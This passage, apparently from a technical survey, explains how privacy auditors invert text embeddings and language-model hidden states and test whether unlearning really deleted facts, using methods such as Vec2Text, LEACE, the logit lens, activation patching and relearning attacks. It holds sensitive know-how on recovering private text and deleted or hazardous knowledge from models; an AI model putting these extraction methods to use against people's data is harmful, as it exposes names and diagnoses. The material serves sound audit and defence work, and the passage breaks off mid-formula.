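The two studies agree closely in the first and last rows. For the middle row, the original study used an unreleased decoder trained for 32-token texts, so Seputis and Langerak had to use one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. Both studies used embeddings from the same model, but the number of exact recoveries fell by more than 90%. An auditor who used the second decoder would have concluded that these embeddings were fairly safe.

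Recovery is also harder for unfamiliar and longer texts. On datasets the decoder was not trained on, Morris and colleagues report a token F1 of 98.6 for questions averaging 16 tokens and 51.5 for news articles cut to 128 tokens. The reproduction matched the first figure but reached only 36.4 on the news articles.

A low score for recovering whole texts can hide the recovery of sensitive details such as patients' names. Morris and colleagues inverted the first 32 tokens of clinical notes that contained fake names inserted by other researchers. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names, compared with 11% from the first guess alone. Seputis and Langerak tested inversion on leaked passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding model to capture. They recovered 36% of the easy passwords and 4% of the hard ones from ada-002 embeddings.

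Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed only five corrections, without beam search. Ignoring capitalisation and spaces at the ends, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets from OpenAI's embeddings. Mistral's figures were lower, between 7.0% and 31.6%, and those for GTR-base were lower still. Training the decoder for OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five GPUs, so a small organisation could carry out the attack.

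The high score for health does not show that medical text is especially easy to recover, because many of those instructions follow templates such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a decoder can complete from patterns learned in training. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they did not test the decoder with shuffled embeddings or score sensitive words separately. A decoder could hardly reproduce a whole instruction without information from its embedding, but the scores don't measure how much of that information it needed.

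An auditor without the resources to train a decoder can use ZSinvert, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) present in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*. It searches for text that matches an embedding and doesn't need a decoder trained for the particular embedding model. They report that it recovers key semantic information, which is a weaker result than recovering the exact text.

### Inverting a language model's hidden states

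A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so its hidden states give an attacker much more data than a single embedding does. Outsiders can obtain these states when a phone runs a model's first layers and a server runs the rest, or when an external monitor checks the states for signs of false answers. The injectivity theorem shows that the states almost surely determine the prompt, so the remaining question is how much access and effort an attacker needs to recover it.

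*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng et al., 2025) compares two approaches. The first, optimisation, requires the model's weights. It starts with adjustable vectors in place of the unknown tokens, changes them by gradient descent until the chosen layer's states match the observed ones, and then replaces each vector with the nearest real token. In deep layers the gradients become too large for this to work, so a second version of this method builds each vector from about 4,000 basis vectors of the model's token embeddings and adjusts only their proportions, which keeps the gradients manageable.

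The first version recovered 52.6% of short prompts exactly from layer 2 of a 32-layer Llama 2 model. The second version recovered 48.2% from layer 8, 31.7% from layer 16, 27.4% from layer 24 and 4.0% from the last layer.

Token F1 rose from 69 at layer 16 to 75 at layer 24, which suggests that the prompt does not gradually disappear, although the preceding figures make it look that way. The model computes layer 24 entirely from earlier layers, so layer 24 cannot contain more information about the prompt than layer 16, and the search must have missed information that was there.

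In the second, generative approach, the attacker runs their own texts through the model, records the hidden states and trains a translation model to turn the states back into text. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights. This approach exactly recovered 61.4% of prompts that resembled the training texts and averaged 26 tokens, but only 13.0% of prompts from a different dataset, which averaged 89 tokens.

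The two approaches also lead to different errors. Optimisation leaves stray tokens, often in other languages, which a reader notices at once. The generative decoder produces clean text but may omit whole sentences, so an auditor can easily mistake a poor reconstruction for a good one.

An attacker who has the model's weights can detect recovery errors without the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski ran each recovered token back through GPT-2 and measured the distance between its hidden state and the observed one. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated distance was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones. An auditor can use this to distinguish a failed search from a successful one that found nothing sensitive.

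They also found that the errors fall mostly on unimportant words. Of 542 wrongly recovered tokens, 417 began a new word, and the most frequent failures were tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. These common tokens have nearly identical embeddings, so a tiny error selects the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits have embeddings that are further apart, and they were recovered more reliably. An inversion can therefore expose every sensitive word in a text even when the rate of exact matches is low.

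### Decoding from a single vector

Many systems keep only the hidden state at the last token. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network, called an adapter, to convert this one vector into several artificial token embeddings. An ordinary language model, left unchanged, then generates the text from those embeddings. It need not be the model that produced the vector.

With Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, the adapter recovered roughly half the words of 16-token Wikipedia passages. The word-overlap score, similar to token F1, fell from 62 for 8-token passages to 36 for 64-token ones. Over the same lengths, a language model's rating of whether the topic was preserved fell only from 93 to 82, so longer passages lost more of their wording than their topic.

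The decoded text can contain convincing errors. One passage introduced a list of people named Rob James, including a singer, and the decoder wrote the same kind of page about Mark Jones, also a singer. Someone checking only the topic would count this as a success, even though the name is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how well their decoder could score from its own knowledge alone. When they trained it on vectors paired with unrelated texts, its token F1 fell from 47.7 to 9.1. BERTScore, which compares meanings using another model's embeddings, fell only from 78 to 40. A BERTScore therefore needs to be compared with a baseline like this one. Elaasar and Lopes report BERTScores above 87 for all their prose texts but give no baseline, so we cannot tell how much of that similarity any fluent English text would achieve.

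The table below compares the methods. The accuracies come from different models and texts, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Access needed | Text length | Best reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, Morris and colleagues | One embedding, queries to the embedding model, training texts | 32 tokens | 92.0% exact, token F1 99 |
| Optimisation, Dong and colleagues | Weights, and states at every position in one layer | Up to 63 tokens | 52.6% exact at layer 2, token F1 88 |
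| Optimisation, Dong and colleagues | The same | 4,112 tokens (one prompt) | Token F1 87 at the middle layer |
| Generative inversion, Dong and colleagues | States at every position in one layer, queries to the model, training texts | 26 tokens on average | 61.4% exact, token F1 97 |
| Gradient search, Słowikowski and Majewski | Weights, and last-layer states at every position | 10 tokens | 97.5% exact |
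| Rep2Text, Zhao and colleagues | One last-token vector, queries to the model, training texts | 32 tokens | Token F1 42 |

### Erasing a concept with a linear projection

A developer may try to remove a single attribute from embeddings while keeping them useful. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and removes the direction it relies on from every vector. It repeats this on the resulting vectors until no linear classifier beats chance. According to *LEACE*, this often removes several dozen directions and damages unrelated information.

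LEACE removes only one direction when the attribute has two values. Let d be the difference between the two groups' average embeddings, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. LEACE replaces each embedding x with

r(x) = x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] · d

The bracket is a single number that measures how far x lies towards one group. It differs by 1 between the two group averages, so the formula removes the whole gap d and leaves both groups with the same average. LEACE changes x the least, measured by mean squared distance, of all the linear adjustments that achieve this.

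Suppose half the biographies in a collection describe women and half describe men. The women's embeddings are split equally between (2, 0) and (2, 2), and the men's are all at (0, 1). The averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), so d is (2, 0). The formula sets every first coordinate to 1, which moves the women's embeddings to (1, 0) and (1, 2) and the men's to (1, 1). Both groups now average (1, 1), so no linear probe can have a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss. However, a linear probe that predicts "woman" when the second coordinate exceeds 1.5 still classifies 75% of the people correctly, compared with 50% for a constant guess. A nonlinear decoder can identify everyone's gender by checking whether the second coordinate equals 1.

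Plots can make linear erasure look more complete than it is. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied LEACE to embeddings of Swiss court summaries in German and French. Before erasure, the embeddings formed two clusters, one for each language, along the direction in which they varied most. Afterwards, the clusters overlapped. The overlap confirms that a linear boundary no longer separates the languages, but it doesn't show whether a nonlinear decoder can still tell them apart.

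To remove an attribute from all of a language model's layers, the LEACE procedure works through them in order. It cleans the first layer's states, passes them on, and fits the next correction to the result. If a developer instead fits every correction to the original model and applies them all together, erasure may fail, because each correction changes what later layers compute.

### Inversion after erasure

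Researchers have rarely run text inversion on embeddings after concept erasure. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) come closest, although they wanted to see what erasure changes, not to audit it. They trained a version of Vec2Text on embeddings of short biographies, removed gender from the embeddings with LEACE, and decoded the results. They then asked readers to identify the gender of the person described.

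Readers judged 85% of the women's original biographies to be about a woman and 11% to be about a man. After erasure and decoding, readers judged 26% to be about a woman and 66% to be about a man, and found the remaining 8% unclear.

Although 92% of the reconstructions had a gender, it was usually wrong, which suggests that the decoder was filling it in and tended to choose male. Counting the reconstructions that have a gender therefore can't show whether erasure failed. To detect a leak, an auditor has to compare the reconstructions of women's and men's biographies. If 26% of the men's reconstructions also read as female, the decoded text reveals nothing about gender, whereas a rate of only 5% would mean that some information had survived.

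The experiment is also a weaker test of LEACE than a real attack would be. Avitan and colleagues trained their decoder on the original embeddings, so it could not learn which patterns left after erasure go with which gender. In one of their examples, the text decoded after erasure still contained the word "his" and a lawyer's full name, Barry Wax. The name alone would lead most readers to assume that the lawyer is a man.

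### Inversion after adding noise

Noise has received more attention, but the early tests share this weakness. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate of GTR-base embeddings. The BLEU score of their reconstructions, a measure of overlap in short phrases, dropped to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only about 2%. Seputis and Langerak confirmed the trend and also found that rounding the coordinates to 8 bits cut BLEU from 59 to 19 on one dataset without making search worse.

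Both studies used decoders trained on clean embeddings. If rounding embeddings doesn't impair search, it probably preserves most of their content, so a decoder trained on rounded embeddings might recover much of it. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who accounts for the noise despite having only noisy embeddings to learn from. The attack worked well enough for them to dispute the assumption that simple Gaussian noise is sufficient protection.

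Other defences concentrate the noise on the parts of an embedding that reveal sensitive information. *TextCrafter* (2025) uses a classifier of personal information to guide the changes. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) take sentences containing names or other sensitive words, make copies without those words, and train a classifier to tell the two apart using as few embedding coordinates as possible. They then add most of the noise to those coordinates. They tested this on six datasets against three attacks, including Vec2Text, and report less leakage and better performance on ordinary tasks than two earlier methods.

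Their method, SPARSE, comes with a guarantee that covers every kind of decoder. If M(x) is the noisy version of embedding x, then for any two embeddings x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) in O] ≤ e^(ε·D(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) in O]

where ε sets the overall amount of noise, and D is the distance between the embeddings, with each coordinate measured relative to its share of the noise. Suppose x and x′ come from letters that differ only in the patient's name, and ε·D is 0.7. Then no decoder can use the noisy vector to raise the odds of one name over the other by more than a factor of e^0.7, or about 2.

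The strength of the bound depends on the choice of coordinates. If the classifier gives a coordinate no weight, SPARSE adds about a thousandth of the noise that a uniform method would. If a trace of the name remains there, D becomes very large and the guarantee is almost meaningless, so an inversion test is still useful despite the proof.

### When the remaining words reveal the attribute

Suppose a hospital has embeddings of 1,000 letters, 200 of them about diabetic patients, and uses LEACE to erase the concept of diabetes from the embeddings. A decoder trained on the erased embeddings never outputs "diabetes", but it outputs "insulin" for 90 of the 200 letters about diabetic patients and 10 of the other 800 letters.

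Always answering "not diabetic" is correct for 80% of the 1,000 letters. Answering "diabetic" when the reconstruction mentions insulin, and "not diabetic" otherwise, is correct for 90 + 790 = 880 letters, or 88%. For the 100 patients whose reconstructions mention insulin, the probability of diabetes rises from 20% to 90%.

A text decoder may still recover information that LEACE has erased. If LEACE erases whether a patient has diabetes, any linear score for "insulin" has the same average for diabetic patients as for the others. But a text decoder is not linear and can combine many weak clues.

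To find out where the information comes from, the auditor can delete every mention of diabetes from the original letters and ask a language model to guess the diagnosis from what remains. If the model is also right 88% of the time, the reconstructions reveal no more about diabetes than the rest of the letter does. The hospital has then kept a promise to remove explicit mentions of the disease, but not a promise that nobody could infer the diagnosis. To prevent that inference, it would have to remove mentions of insulin as well, which makes the embeddings less useful for medical research.

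Names are easier to judge, because a decoder can almost never infer them from the rest of a letter. If it returns a patient's unusual full name that was not in its training texts, the name must have come from the embedding.

### Running an embedding audit

These results suggest the following procedure for checking scrubbed embeddings:

1. List the target words or the attribute for each text, and decide in advance what score would count as failure.
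2. Split the texts so that no person in the test set appears in the decoder's training set. Otherwise the decoder can reproduce names it has memorised.
3. Train the decoder on scrubbed embeddings of texts about as long as those under test. If it uses a correction loop like Vec2Text's, scrub the embedding of each guess before comparing it with the target.
4. Train the same kind of decoder on the original embeddings. If it cannot recover the target words even from these, the test has no power to detect a failure.
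5. Give the first decoder scrubbed embeddings that belong to other texts, to measure what it writes from habit.
6. Ask a language model to guess the target words from the original text with those words blanked out.
7. Score the target words separately from the rest of the text in all four cases.

Step 3 matters because the scrubbed target no longer matches the ordinary embedding of the correct text, so a loop that skips the scrubbing would move away from that text. Even with step 3, two texts that differ only in what the scrubbing removed match the target equally well. The decoder's training then determines which one it produces, which could explain why readers in Avitan and colleagues' experiment mistook many women for men.

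An example shows the reason for step 7. Suppose a letter has 20 different tokens, two of which form the patient's name. A reconstruction that gets everything right except the name has a token F1 of 90 but doesn't leak the name, while one that gets only the name right leaks it completely with a token F1 of 10.

Suppose an audit recovers 89% of names from the original embeddings, 6% from the scrubbed ones, 1% from shuffled ones and 1% by guessing from context. The scrubbing removed most of the names, but with enough test letters, the gap of five percentage points between the scrubbed embeddings and the two baselines is evidence that some names are still readable. If guessing from context had also recovered 6%, the scrubbed embeddings would have added nothing to what can be inferred from the other words.

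If the decoder recovers nothing, the auditor should try a different kind of inversion method before reporting a pass. ZSinvert is an option because it doesn't need a decoder trained for the embedding model, though the auditor would again have to scrub the embedding of every text ZSinvert tries.

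## Reading deleted facts from a language model's layers

A language model may still store Anna's diagnosis even if it no longer outputs it. To check, an auditor can give the model a prompt such as "Anna's diagnosis is" and look for the answer in the hidden states. The prompt doesn't contain the diagnosis, so if the auditor can recover it more accurately than by a good guess, the information must come from the weights.

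Diabetes is common, though, so a model that never trained on Anna's letter may also rank "diabetes" highly. Researchers therefore still need to compare the result with that of a model retrained without the letter, which they have not always done.

### The logit lens

A language model predicts the next token by multiplying the last layer's hidden state by an unembedding matrix W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state h(ℓ) of an earlier layer ℓ:

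D(ℓ) = softmax(W · h(ℓ))

D(ℓ) is roughly the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ. The auditor needs the model's weights but doesn't have to train anything.

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used the lens to recover facts they had tried to delete. They edited GPT-J, an open language model, with a method called ROME, which changed one layer's weights until the model answered a chosen question with the word "dummy". The old answer often ranked highly in intermediate layers but disappeared by the last one. In their illustration, the deleted answer is "Spain". The probabilities below are invented to show the pattern.

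| Layer | "the" | "a" | "Spain" | "dummy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 17 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 18 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Last | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Patil and colleagues designed two attacks around this pattern. The Head Projection attack lists the most probable tokens at each layer. If it kept the top two tokens per layer, it would collect "the", "a" and "dummy" in this example and miss "Spain". The Probability Delta attack lists the tokens whose probability rises or falls most between neighbouring layers. "Spain" has the largest rise from layer 16 to 17 and the largest fall from layer 17 to 18, so this attack finds it.

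An attack counts as successful if the answer is among a small number of candidates, usually 20. An attacker may be able to try several answers, as with passwords, and a person whose phone number appears in a list of ten would hardly consider it deleted.

Of 587 facts that GPT-J knew before editing, Head Projection recovered 37% and Probability Delta 38%. When limited to a single candidate, Probability Delta still recovered 18%. Deletion failed most often with MEMIT, a related method that edits several layers. On a second set of questions, Head Projection recovered 89% of the facts that MEMIT had supposedly deleted.

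They also tried to defend against the attacks by training the edited model to make the lens's predictions as uncertain as possible at every layer. This cut the two attacks' success rate to about 2% on the first set of facts. However, rewording the question and sampling the model's answers still recovered 28% of the deleted facts, almost the same as before, so an auditor who relied on the lens alone would have wrongly passed the model.

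The recovery rates include some lucky guesses. If a question asks for a country, 20 candidates may include the right one by chance, and Patil and colleagues didn't compare their edited models with one that had never learned the facts.

Later audits also looked for the answer in intermediate layers but read it differently, because the logit lens can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the lens assumes an intermediate state is already in the format that the output layer expects. If unlearning changes the state's format, the lens may miss a fact that is still there. *PatchLens* (2026) also notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, so the model may not use an answer that the lens shows.

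The lens is still useful for a quick comparison. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to a model after unlearning at different layers. Unlearning at layer 30 left the lens's recall of the English forget set essentially unchanged, at 29.4%. Unlearning at layer 2 cut recall of the Hindi retain set from 30.1% to 3.5%, damaging knowledge the model should have kept. An auditor who ran the lens only on the forget set could have mistaken that damage for successful removal.

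### Three benchmarks

Most audits of unlearned language models use one of three public benchmarks, and the choice largely determines whether a proper reference model is available.

TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn some, most often 20 authors covered by a total of 400 questions. Because the authors don't exist, pretraining can't have taught the model anything about them. A model fine-tuned on only the other 180 authors therefore serves as the retrained model and takes little compute to produce.

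MUSE uses BBC news articles and Harry Potter material. It tests separately whether the model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content. A model that can no longer reproduce the wording may still answer those questions correctly, and it may also have learned about real events or a famous book from other sources.

WMDP uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a stand-in for dangerous abilities. Models learn this knowledge during pretraining, so producing a reference model would mean finding all the relevant documents and pretraining again without them.

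### Reading names with a better lens

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, address both the format problem and the guessing problem. Their audit, J-Access, uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the later layers would transform a hidden state before it applies the unembedding matrix:

scores = W · Norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ))

J(ℓ) is a table of derivatives, averaged over ordinary text, that records how a small change at layer ℓ affects the state at a later layer. Norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output.

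They ask the model questions that point to a forgotten author without naming them, and keep only those where the model's answer doesn't give the name away. An author counts as accessible if any part of the name is among the top ten tokens at any of several middle-to-late layers. With that many chances, even a model that has never seen the author will sometimes succeed. So they compare the share of accessible authors, A, in three models:

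J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_retrained) / (A_original − A_retrained)

If the shares are 62% for the unlearned model, 20% for the retrained one and 80% for the original, the score is (62 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.7. A score of 0 means the unlearned model matches the retrained one, and 1 means it matches the original.

Song and colleagues ran this on 398 publicly released models that had been unlearned on TOFU using eight methods. In 85% of them, access was higher than in the retrained model, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The median score was 0.69. It was 0.00 for NPO, which trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely, and 1.00 for IdkNLL, which trains it to give replies like "I don't know".

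Two further controls make it unlikely that the lens was reacting to author questions in general. The signal disappeared for comparable authors the models had never seen, and the original signal was stronger than the signal for matched decoy names.

The J-Access score is more informative about a model as a whole than about any single fact. Models with higher scores needed fewer steps to relearn the forgotten material (rank correlation −0.70), but the score did not predict which facts would come back. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. A low score therefore offers little reassurance to someone who wants a particular fact deleted.

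### Splitting what a probe can decode

Goel and colleagues measure something less specific. They run texts through the original and unlearned models and train probes to predict which texts belong to the forget set. They then use partial information decomposition, which divides information between two sources, to separate the information unlearning removed from what it left.

Let Y be 1 for forget-set texts and 0 for others, and let B and U be the original and unlearned models' representations of a text. The residual part is what both representations reveal about Y:

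residual = H(Y) − min ½ [loss of f₁ on B + loss of f₂ on U]

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing a representation. The probes f₁ and f₂ must make the same prediction for every text, so f₁ can't benefit from a clue that only the original model provides. The removed part is the remaining information in the original model:

removed = I(Y; B) − residual

The table gives the results, in bits, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and RMU pushes the hidden states for forget-set texts towards a random target.

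| Model | Removed | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained | – | 0.002 |

The most important result is that the retrained model shows almost no residue. If names or topics in the texts explained the residue, the retrained model would show it too. This result depends on how the texts are split. If questions about one author appear in both the probe's training set and its test set, the probe can learn the author's name, which every model's hidden states contain. An auditor repeating the test should keep all the questions about an author in the same set.

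The order of the methods is more reliable than the exact numbers. By definition, the removed and residual information add up to the information in the original model, which is the same for every method. In the table, they add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so at least some of the estimates must be inaccurate. The methods rank in the same order on Gemma and Qwen models.

Goel and colleagues also measured how the residue correlates with the success of two attacks. One briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on harmless data, and the correlations were between 0.60 and 0.71. The other removes a direction associated with refusing to answer, and the correlations were between 0.45 and 0.56. A membership inference score had a lower correlation in every case. The residue therefore appears to track something attackers can exploit, although it measures whether a text was in the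 forget set, not whether anyone can read a fact from the model.

That difference may explain why RMU does well here and badly elsewhere. Song and colleagues measured a median J-Access score of 0.88 for RMU, close to the original model's score. Pushing hidden states towards a random target could disrupt the patterns that a linear probe relies on while leaving much of the content readable by other means. RMU's settings also matter, since Song and colleagues found some RMU models with scores near zero.

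### Training a decoder for the answers

The logit lens and the model's output can also both miss the same facts, because they use the same unembedding matrix. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a hidden state can carry a fact in a direction that doesn't show up in the probabilities this matrix produces. Adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the probabilities, so any direction that raises all the scores equally has no effect on the output.

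Suppose the vocabulary contains only "yes" and "no", with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the unembedding matrix. The state (−2, 3) gives "yes" a score of 1 and "no" a score of 3. The state (−2, −3) gives them −5 and −3. "No" leads by 2 in both cases, so the output probabilities are identical. If the second coordinate is 3 whenever the true answer is "yes" and −3 whenever it is "no", a probe can recover the true answer perfectly from the state, even though the output probabilities don't depend on it.

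The theorem also covers directions that are nearly invisible in the output. If a direction changes the scores by at most ε, beyond a shift shared by all of them, then the output contains at most ε² times the variance of the signal along that direction in information about the fact. The amount of information in the hidden state doesn't depend on ε. A model could therefore hide knowledge in this way, but the theorem doesn't show that unlearning methods cause this.

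Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for such knowledge by training a new output matrix for each layer. They started each matrix as a copy of the unlearned model's own output matrix, trained it to produce the correct answers to 80% of the forget-set questions, and tested it on the other 20%. They used Llama models on TOFU and MUSE's news articles, and Zephyr-7B on the biology part of WMDP.

One news question asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 returned the correct answer, 2005. Across the benchmarks, the decoders usually recovered more than the models' own outputs revealed.

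RMU is another case where the result depends on the test. It appeared to forget more than NPO or SimNPO on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, scoring 31.2% against about 42% for each of the others, but it leaked more than they did when the decoders had to write out the answers. A model only has to misrank a few options to fail a multiple-choice question, so its score can drop a lot even if it has lost little of the content.

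These results are suggestive, but Reisizadeh and colleagues did not train decoders on a model that had never seen the forget set. A decoder trained on 80% of the answers learns their format and topics, and perhaps facts that help with the other 20%. It might also sometimes guess a recent year correctly. Training the same decoders on a TOFU retrained model would have shown how much of the recovery came from this learning and guessing.

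Some of the unlearning was also incomplete judging by the models' outputs alone. On TOFU, the original model's answers agreed with the correct ones 26.7% of the time, and after unlearning with NPO, SimNPO or RMU, the models' answers still agreed 15.6% to 18.6% of the time. On the news questions, NPO lowered the score only from 63.7 to 41.3. The evidence for hidden knowledge is more interesting for word-for-word recall of news articles, where NPO had reduced the output score from 56.3 to 0.3 and the decoders still recovered some of the text. Some of that overlap may not come from memory, though, because any fluent continuation of a news story will share some words with the real one.

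### From decoding to patching

A successful decoder shows that a hidden state contains information, but the model might be unable to use it. Activation patching tests more directly whether a model can use the information. The auditor copies a hidden state from one model into another during a run and checks whether the receiving model can still produce the answer.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned this into a score called the Unlearning Depth Score, or UDS. It works as follows:

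1. Feed a question and its correct answer to the original model, and record the log-probability it gives to each answer token.
2. Run the same text through the retrained model. Copy its state at one layer into the original model at the positions that predict the answer, let the original model finish, and record how far the log-probability falls. A large drop means that the original model's state at this layer contained knowledge that the retrained model lacks.
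3. Repeat step 2 with the unlearned model's state.
4. Do this for every layer, and ignore layers where the drop in step 2 is 0.05 or less.

Write R(ℓ) for the drop with the retrained model's state and U(ℓ) for the drop with the unlearned model's. The share erased at layer ℓ is U(ℓ)/R(ℓ), cut off at 0 and 1. UDS is the average of these shares, weighted by R(ℓ). If R is 0.5 and 1.5 at two layers and U is 0.1 and 0.6, the shares are 0.2 and 0.4, and the score is

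(0.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.35

A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's states are no more helpful than the retrained model's, and 0 means that the knowledge is intact.

This reverses Jang and colleagues' restoration test on images, in which the auditor injected the original model's features into the unlearned model and so supplied part of the answer. Here, the original model decodes states taken from the unlearned model. The original model contains the answer and contributes to the output, but it contributes equally when decoding the retrained model's states, which is why step 2 is needed.

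Lee and colleagues compared patching with the logit lens on one question, whose answer was "historical fiction". The model had been trained with IdkDPO, another method that teaches it to say "I don't know". The table shows the share of the knowledge that was erased according to each test.

| Layer | Logit lens | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
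| 13 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 15 (last) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overall | 0.80 | 0.21 |

An auditor using only the lens would have concluded that the middle layers had lost the fact. But the original model's later layers could still turn the same states into the right answer, so unlearning had probably changed how the fact was encoded without removing it. The tests agree at the last layer because only the unembedding step remains after it.

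Lee and colleagues tested the score on a larger scale, using 30 models trained with the TOFU forget set and 30 trained without it. Given one model of each kind, UDS correctly identified which was which 97.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the logit lens and 64.8% for CKA. CKA probably did worse because unlearning can rearrange representations without removing what they contain. Models trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, so the score is roughly proportional to the amount of data left out.

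They suggest 0.77, the value that best separated their own 60 models, as the boundary between erased and retained. This boundary may not transfer to other models or data.

An average can also hide large differences between facts. After unlearning with IdkNLL, one model scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on all others, including those about names and book titles. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to say "I don't know" changes deeper layers when the answer is "yes" because the two partly contradict each other, whereas "I don't know" does not contradict a person's name.

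UDS has some limits as an audit. The auditor gives the model the earlier tokens of the answer, so "fiction" is easy to predict after "historical". Comparing the model with the retrained one corrects for this, but the first token is still the cleanest evidence. Because the score is capped at 1, a model that unlearning has badly damaged also looks the same as one that has forgotten exactly what it should.

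Patching and the Jacobian lens mostly agree. Song and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.72 across models between J-Access, where a high score means the knowledge was retained, and UDS, where a high score means it was erased. But the two tests can give opposite results for the same unlearning method. UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own outputs with the forgotten answers made less likely, had a median J-Access score of 0.88, so most of the knowledge seemed accessible. Lee and colleagues' chosen UNDIAL model had a UDS of 0.87, which counts as erased. A median over many models need not match the score of one selected model, but an auditor who can run only one of these tests should be less confident in the result.

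An auditor who has no retrained model can skip step 2 and average the drops from step 3. This average ranked 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as the full score, so the auditor can use it to choose between methods, but not to judge whether the best one is good enough.

### Where the weights changed

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares different kinds of text instead of different models for WMDP, where no retrained model exists. TRIAGE measures how much unlearning changed the model's sensitivity to hazardous text, to neighbouring text whose content the model should retain (ordinary biology, for instance) and to general text from Wikipedia. It doesn't try to recover any knowledge.

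For each weight i, the sensitivity F(i) is the average of the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts. A weight has a large F(i) if changing it slightly would noticeably change how well the model predicts those texts. With F and F′ as the lists of sensitivities before and after unlearning, the shift is

‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖ × 100%

Ataee and Triantafillou sort the results into four classes. The table shows one method from each class for Llama-3.1-8B, with 95% confidence intervals. DPO, like NPO, is a form of preference training.

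| Method | Hazardous text (%) | Neighbouring text (%) | General text (%) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.21 ± 0.17 | No-op |
| RMU | 7.05 ± 0.32 | 6.04 ± 1.19 | 0.24 ± 0.17 | Partially localised |
| DPO | 7.60 ± 1.88 | 17.82 ± 2.09 | 0.22 ± 0.20 | Collateral dominant |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17 ± 2.65 | 6.86 ± 4.84 | 15.26 ± 16.1 | Globally destructive |

DPO clearly changed the neighbouring text more than its target. RMU was the only one of 12 methods classed as localised on this model, but even that classification is uncertain because the confidence intervals for hazardous and neighbouring text overlap. The interval for gradient ascent on general text includes zero, but the model's ability to predict general text also collapsed, which supports the method's label.

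The classes describe one run on one model. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B.

A large shift doesn't show that knowledge is gone. Ataee and Triantafillou note that it could equally reflect suppression or a change in how the model expresses what it knows. The model unlearned with RMU, which showed a 7% shift, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions after a short relearning attack. A very small shift is easier to interpret on WMDP. ATU and two other methods barely changed the model, and its accuracy stayed at the original level, so an auditor has little reason to invert it.

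On TOFU and on MUSE's news articles, most runs also produced shifts near zero. These results are ambiguous because removing a few recently learned facts may require only a tiny change. TRIAGE is therefore best used to decide which models need closer testing and to check whether apparent forgetting is actually general damage to the model.

### Removing a direction

If unlearning works by adding something that blocks the knowledge, removing the block should bring the knowledge back. An independent researcher tested this on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WMDP's biology questions. The original model answered 73.2% of them correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

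To remove a direction v, with length 1, from a hidden state h, the auditor computes

h′ = h − (h·v) v

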